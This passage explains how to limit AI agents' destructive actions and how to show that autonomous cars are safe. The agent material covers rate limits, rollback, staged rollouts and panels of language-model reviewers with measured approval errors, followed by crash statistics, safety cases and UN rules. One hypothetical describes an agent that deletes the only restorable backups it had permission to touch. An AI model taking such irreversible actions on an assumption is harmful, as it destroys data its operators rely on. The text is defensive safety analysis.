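Separating databases is one way to limit an agent's scope. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further and gives the agent no direct access. The agent submits a request that names the target, the operation and the conditions that must hold, and a separate program carries it out. For example, the agent may ask to remove files over 30 days old from one folder, provided a usable backup still exists.

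When an agent is allowed to delete files, the conditions for deletion matter as much as the folder. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, an agent has to free up space on a backup disk. It finds a folder called "active," assumes it contains backups still being written, and deletes the only copies from which the database could be restored. The agent had permission to delete files there, so restricting it to certain folders would not have been enough to stop it.

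Rate limits give people time to notice mistakes. If an agent may delete at most 10 records a minute and someone notices a mistake after five minutes, the agent has deleted no more than 50. Without a limit, one command could delete a million. But under the same limit, a legitimate cleanup of a million records would take more than two months, so large jobs need separate approval.

A *staged rollout* applies a change to a few computers first and continues only if they keep working. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without staging it. No AI was involved, but an agent that manages many computers could make the same mistake. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Withdrawing the update didn't repair them, and many needed fixing by hand because they could no longer start normally.

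The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If each updated computer has a chance p of showing it during the trial, the chance that at least one of n computers does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each computer has a 5% chance of showing a fault, a trial on 10 computers would reveal it only 40% of the time, while a trial on 60 would do so 95% of the time. Rolling out a change in stages also can't help with an action that happens all at once, such as deleting a database.

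*Rollback*, returning a system to an earlier state, limits the damage when everything else has failed. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that saves a copy of any file, setting or database entry before a destructive change. The paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, where a saved copy doesn't help. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, which repairs cloud services in small batches of actions. It records its actions and reverses any batch that makes the problem worse.

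Rolling a system back to an earlier state can destroy good data along with the bad. If a shop takes 200 orders a minute and backs up its database once an hour, restoring the last backup could lose up to 12,000 orders. To undo only the agent's changes, the system must have recorded what each action changed and what later depended on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that even fewer could roll back effects on the outside world. Backups must also be kept out of the agent's reach, or one mistaken deletion could remove both the data and the backup.

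### Using one language model to judge another

Fixed rules can't recognize every harmful change, so developers often use a second language model to review what the first one proposes. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that the reviewer often shares the first model's training background and blind spots. In their own system, a fixed set of rules and a validated physics simulation make the final decision. This works for aircraft and orbits, but developers rarely have an equivalent simulation to predict whether a company will need a particular database next week.

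He and Yu tested whether a more varied panel of reviewers would help. They wrote 500 artificial scenarios about managing servers, databases and access rights, some based on patterns from public incidents. They used 100 to tune the system and the rest to test it, leaving ambiguous cases out of the main results:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
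| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Adding reviewers didn't help when they all used the same model, though this may be partly because that panel used a smaller model than some of the others. In the varied panel, one reviewer might look for security problems while another checks that the database can still be restored. Some reviewers could veto a change.

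The 0.3% figure comes from only 120 different unsafe scenarios, each run five times, and the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the definitions of what was unsafe. The figure also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated a common-cause failure, in which the reviewers' errors always coincided, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Shared errors may be most likely in unfamiliar situations, since models trained on similar text would lack the same knowledge.

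The panel also takes time. Two reviewers took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, and seven took 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. These delays are acceptable for a new firewall rule but far too long for SOL's core-lending program, which makes a new prediction every 25 milliseconds. If an agent proposed 1,000 safe changes a day, the panel would reject about 31 of them, and people would then have to review or abandon those changes.

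### Acting during an outage or attack

Human approval is slower still. He and Yu assumed, without measuring it, that a person on call would typically take 12 minutes to approve a change. That delay hardly matters on a quiet day, but during an outage that costs a company $5,000 a minute, waiting for one approval would cost $60,000.

Companies can approve certain reversible actions in advance, such as restarting a program, moving traffic to other servers or disconnecting a computer that may be under attack. The agent can then disconnect the computer at once, while a person decides whether to erase it. Each of these actions still needs a limit. Disconnecting one office laptop does little harm if the alarm is false, but disconnecting the server that handles payments would cause an outage.

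## How can anyone show that such a system is safe enough?

An engineer can test a server restart thousands of times in one night, but nobody can test for fatal car crashes that way, because they are rare even among human drivers. A company therefore needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that its cars aren't dangerous, though if they are, it can find out within days.

### How many miles it takes

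Suppose a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile on average. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore:

3/n

By the *rule of three*, if human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.19 for 2024 and projects 1.10 for 2025, which raises the requirement to 273 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate tends to be higher in the second half of the year.

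Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the required 273 million, but Waymo says it is still too little to compare fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. The rule of three also applies only if nobody has died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles.

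Safety comparisons also depend on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which another car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this one would count against the company even if its car could not have prevented it. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural highways, where Waymo hardly drives.

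Miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about new software. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs about 16 months to cover 273 million miles. If the company released new software every month and treated each release as a new system, it would have about 17 million miles of evidence per release. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the system's death rate would be about 16 times the human rate.

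Most of a car's behavior stays the same from one software release to the next, so some of the old evidence still applies, but it is hard to say how much. For example, Waymo's 2025 change to its prediction software unintentionally changed how long its cars waited for school buses.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a company can use them to assess safety sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 1.6 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, so a fleet could show that it was no worse by driving about 2 million miles without such a crash. But a lower rate of airbag crashes is evidence of fewer deaths only if the two rates fall together. Waymo argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes by design, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from the usual causes, but it doesn't help much in estimating deaths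 from causes unique to software.

### What the crash studies found

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers all 271.3 million miles. The company compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% that people don't report.

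The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government in those years, so the researchers first picked out the crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, the counts were 64 for Waymo's driverless cars and 900,509 for human drivers over 222 billion miles.

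A third study, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, counted insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes its results for 25.3 million miles.

| Study | Outcome | Compared with human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85–99% |
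| | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer | 60–76% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property-damage claims | 88% fewer | not given |
| | Injury claims | 92% fewer | not given |

The ranges are calculated from the number of crashes, as if the human rate were known exactly. They account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. The range for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

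The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The other study covers different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate by giving more weight to the areas where it drives most. So although both studies find a benefit in San Francisco, its size depends heavily on the method.

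Part of the difference in injuries arises because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of similar severity and found that someone was injured in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles and 28% of those involving automated ones. When Jang counted only automated cars with people in them, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply for crash rates, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

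The human average in these studies is also worse because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with newer cars that have driver-assistance features makes less difference. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

All three studies depend on mileage that only Waymo publishes, so no one can calculate comparable rates for Tesla, Zoox or other companies. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars. This comparison can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often.

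The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions and compared its answers with separate data on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, those data indicated that the automated car had run into the other vehicle. The model's answer matched in only seven, even though Jang had instructed it to judge by the point of contact alone. The descriptions also left out some recorded injuries, which made 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury seem too minor to report to the police. A study that relied on the descriptions alone would make automated cars look better than they are.

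### Why a good average can hide a repeated error

Even a large reduction in crashes can leave particular problems unsolved. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Jang's results suggest that the other vehicle usually hits the self-driving car.

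An unusual error can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose a fleet makes a certain mistake once every million miles, and one mistake in 100 injures someone. Over 271 million miles, it would make the mistake 271 times and injure people in about three crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would hardly change. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but a software update can make a whole fleet start doing so on the same day.

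The comparison leaves out some errors. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles, so they can't be used to measure the danger of its cars entering closed lanes, which led California to bar them from its freeways. The figures also include almost no driving in snow, because it rarely snows in the cities compared.

Events that affect many cars at once are also hard to assess because each event counts as only one test. The San Francisco blackout tested how Waymo's service copes with a blackout only once, even though more than 800 of its cars were in the area. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one blackout in ten would overwhelm the remote staff, a company would need about 30 blackouts without a failure, however many miles its cars had driven in normal conditions.

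### What simulation and track tests can find

A simulator can present a car with more dangerous situations in a day than it would meet in years on the road. In simplified form, it estimates the crash rate as:

r = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

where f is how often a situation occurs per mile and c is the chance that the car crashes in it. Testing can measure c well if the simulated sensors and road users behave realistically. The values of f have to come from real traffic. A situation that nobody included adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, so the estimate can be too low without any sign that something is missing.

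Tests can rule out an unsafe system much faster than they can confirm a safe one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. A good result would have been harder to interpret, because the tests might have missed something.

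Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows the software can avoid many crashes that kill people today. But every crash in the set began with a human mistake, so the test can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause, such as dragging someone while pulling over.

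### Breaking parts on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Engineers might disconnect a camera, delay a message or make the planner crash. Waiting for such faults to happen on their own would take too long.

This method can cover some unknown causes, because engineers can inject the effect instead of the cause. For example, Bansal and colleagues made a simulated car drive as if it had not detected an obstacle. The test was valid for any cause of the missed detection, including causes nobody had thought of. But it could not show how often detections would fail, or what would happen if the same cause also affected the lane estimate.

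Testing every combination of faults quickly becomes impossible. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the result can also depend on when each fault occurs. Engineers therefore have to test only the combinations that seem most likely or most harmful, such as two computers losing power together.

They also have to test the monitor and the fallback as one system. Suppose a monitor detects 99 of 100 obstacles, and a backup controller stops the car in 99% of tests that start 30 meters from the obstacle. If 20 of the 99 alarms come when the car is already too close to stop, the combined system succeeds about 78% of the time, not the 98% you would get by multiplying the two rates. Separate tests would miss this because neither measures the time between the alarm and the last moment to brake.

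A combined test should also include false alarms, since an unnecessary stop on a freeway can cause a crash. The test should continue until the car is safely parked or driving normally again. In the Cruise crash, the car detected the collision and started its planned response, which dragged the woman along the road.

Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that an AI model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that the whole system will work correctly or fail safely in unfamiliar conditions, because information can be lost or distorted between its parts. They want tests of the whole system to be used to set the monitor's alarm thresholds and identify the failures that the backup must handle.

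### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof covers cases that nobody has tested. Rueß and Burton express the safety of an emergency braking system as:

EB(S) ⊆ S

S is the set of known safe states, and the condition is that emergency braking which starts in S always leaves the car in S. If engineers can prove this, they don't need to test every speed and distance.

The proof holds only while its assumptions do, as with the guarantees of safety filters. If the assumptions fail once in 10,000 hours, and one such failure in 100 leads to a crash, the car will crash about once in a million hours even if the proof is correct. Engineers still need measurements and tests to find those two numbers. A monitor can check some assumptions during operation, such as how hard the car can brake, but not the ones nobody noticed making.

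Proofs are also hard to apply to large learned models because, according to Zheng and colleagues, the models are so large and it is difficult to state exactly what they should do. A proof that a network gives the same answer after a small change to an image doesn't show that the answer was right. Rueß and Burton add that traditional safety certification requires a complete specification in advance, which can't be written for public roads.

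### Connecting the evidence in a safety case

No single method is enough, so developers combine several in a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. The main claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain. A supporting claim could be that the car stops safely if its main computer fails. The evidence would include fault-injection tests, measured response times and a proof that the backup takes over. Developers also have to state the assumptions behind the argument, for example that the main and backup computers have separate power supplies.

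This makes the reasoning easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask whether the tests included wet roads, or whether the two computers share a cooling system. But if nobody has thought of a hazard, the safety case won't mention it, and nothing in the case will show that it is missing.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

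Data from the road can expose such mistakes if the developer decides in advance what would disprove each claim. For example, a company that claims its cars recognize closed lanes could set a limit on how many times they enter one per million miles. If the cars exceed the limit, the company has to withdraw the claim and restrict where they drive, even if nobody has been hurt. This helps the company respond sooner after the first surprise, but it doesn't predict unknown hazards.

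### What standards and regulations require

Several technical standards cover parts of this work. They are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them:

| Document | Main subject | Monitoring and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 (2021 edition) | Runtime assurance for aircraft | A trusted monitor must switch from the unproved function to a recovery function in time |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that misreads a scene | Developers must look for unknown dangerous situations and keep watching for them after release |
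| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | The safety case must cover faults, fallbacks and measurements from the road |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Machine learning in aviation | Developers must define the operating domain and monitor whether the system is still inside it |

The 2024 guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not fully autonomous ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 plan for AI distinguishes models that don't change once in service from those that keep learning.

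None of these documents sets one response time for every system. Developers have to work it out from the hazard, the speed and the fallback. An earlier United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, does give a formula. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision as long as the time to impact is greater than:

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. This is the stopping-distance deadline in another form, with braking at 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.35 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the car must cope with any cut-in that leaves about 1.2 seconds or more, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

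The new UN rules for fully driverless vehicles take a broader approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted them on June 24, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Regulation 185 and says the forum's experts changed the fallback and data-recording requirements shortly before the vote. An official told CTV News that the regulation should take effect in January 2027.

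Under the UN rules, manufacturers will have to present a safety case, submit their safety management to audits, monitor their vehicles continuously and record safety data. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must use credible simulation, track and road tests. According to Sidley, the draft rules set no single performance score that every vehicle must reach. Regulators can therefore consider many kinds of evidence, but two authorities could judge the same safety case differently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

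### How much evidence should be enough

Before release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough, which it defines as the "absence of unreasonable risk." It says its crash statistics confirm that decision afterward. In some pre-release tests, the company compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. But Waymo sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them, so outsiders have to trust a process they can only partly see.

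Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect cars. It cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But a slight improvement is hard to confirm. A fleet would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to show statistically that it causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take over a century. The argument is much stronger for a fleet that has 82% fewer injury crashes, because a few million miles are enough to detect a difference of that size.

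Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the work on UL 4600, thinks that a better average is not enough. A fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting more of the risk onto pedestrians, though Waymo's figures don't show this on surface streets, where its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A fleet could also keep making an error that would count as negligence in a human driver, and the recalls show that this happens.

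After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*) that companies should need additional permits as their fleets grow. This would address a risk that can't be measured by miles driven, since a service that copes with 100 stranded cars may fail with 3,000. Cummings also wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

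IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report their mileage or whether a person was supervising the car. Requiring them to report both would cost little compared with running the fleets and would let researchers check every company the way they can now check only one.
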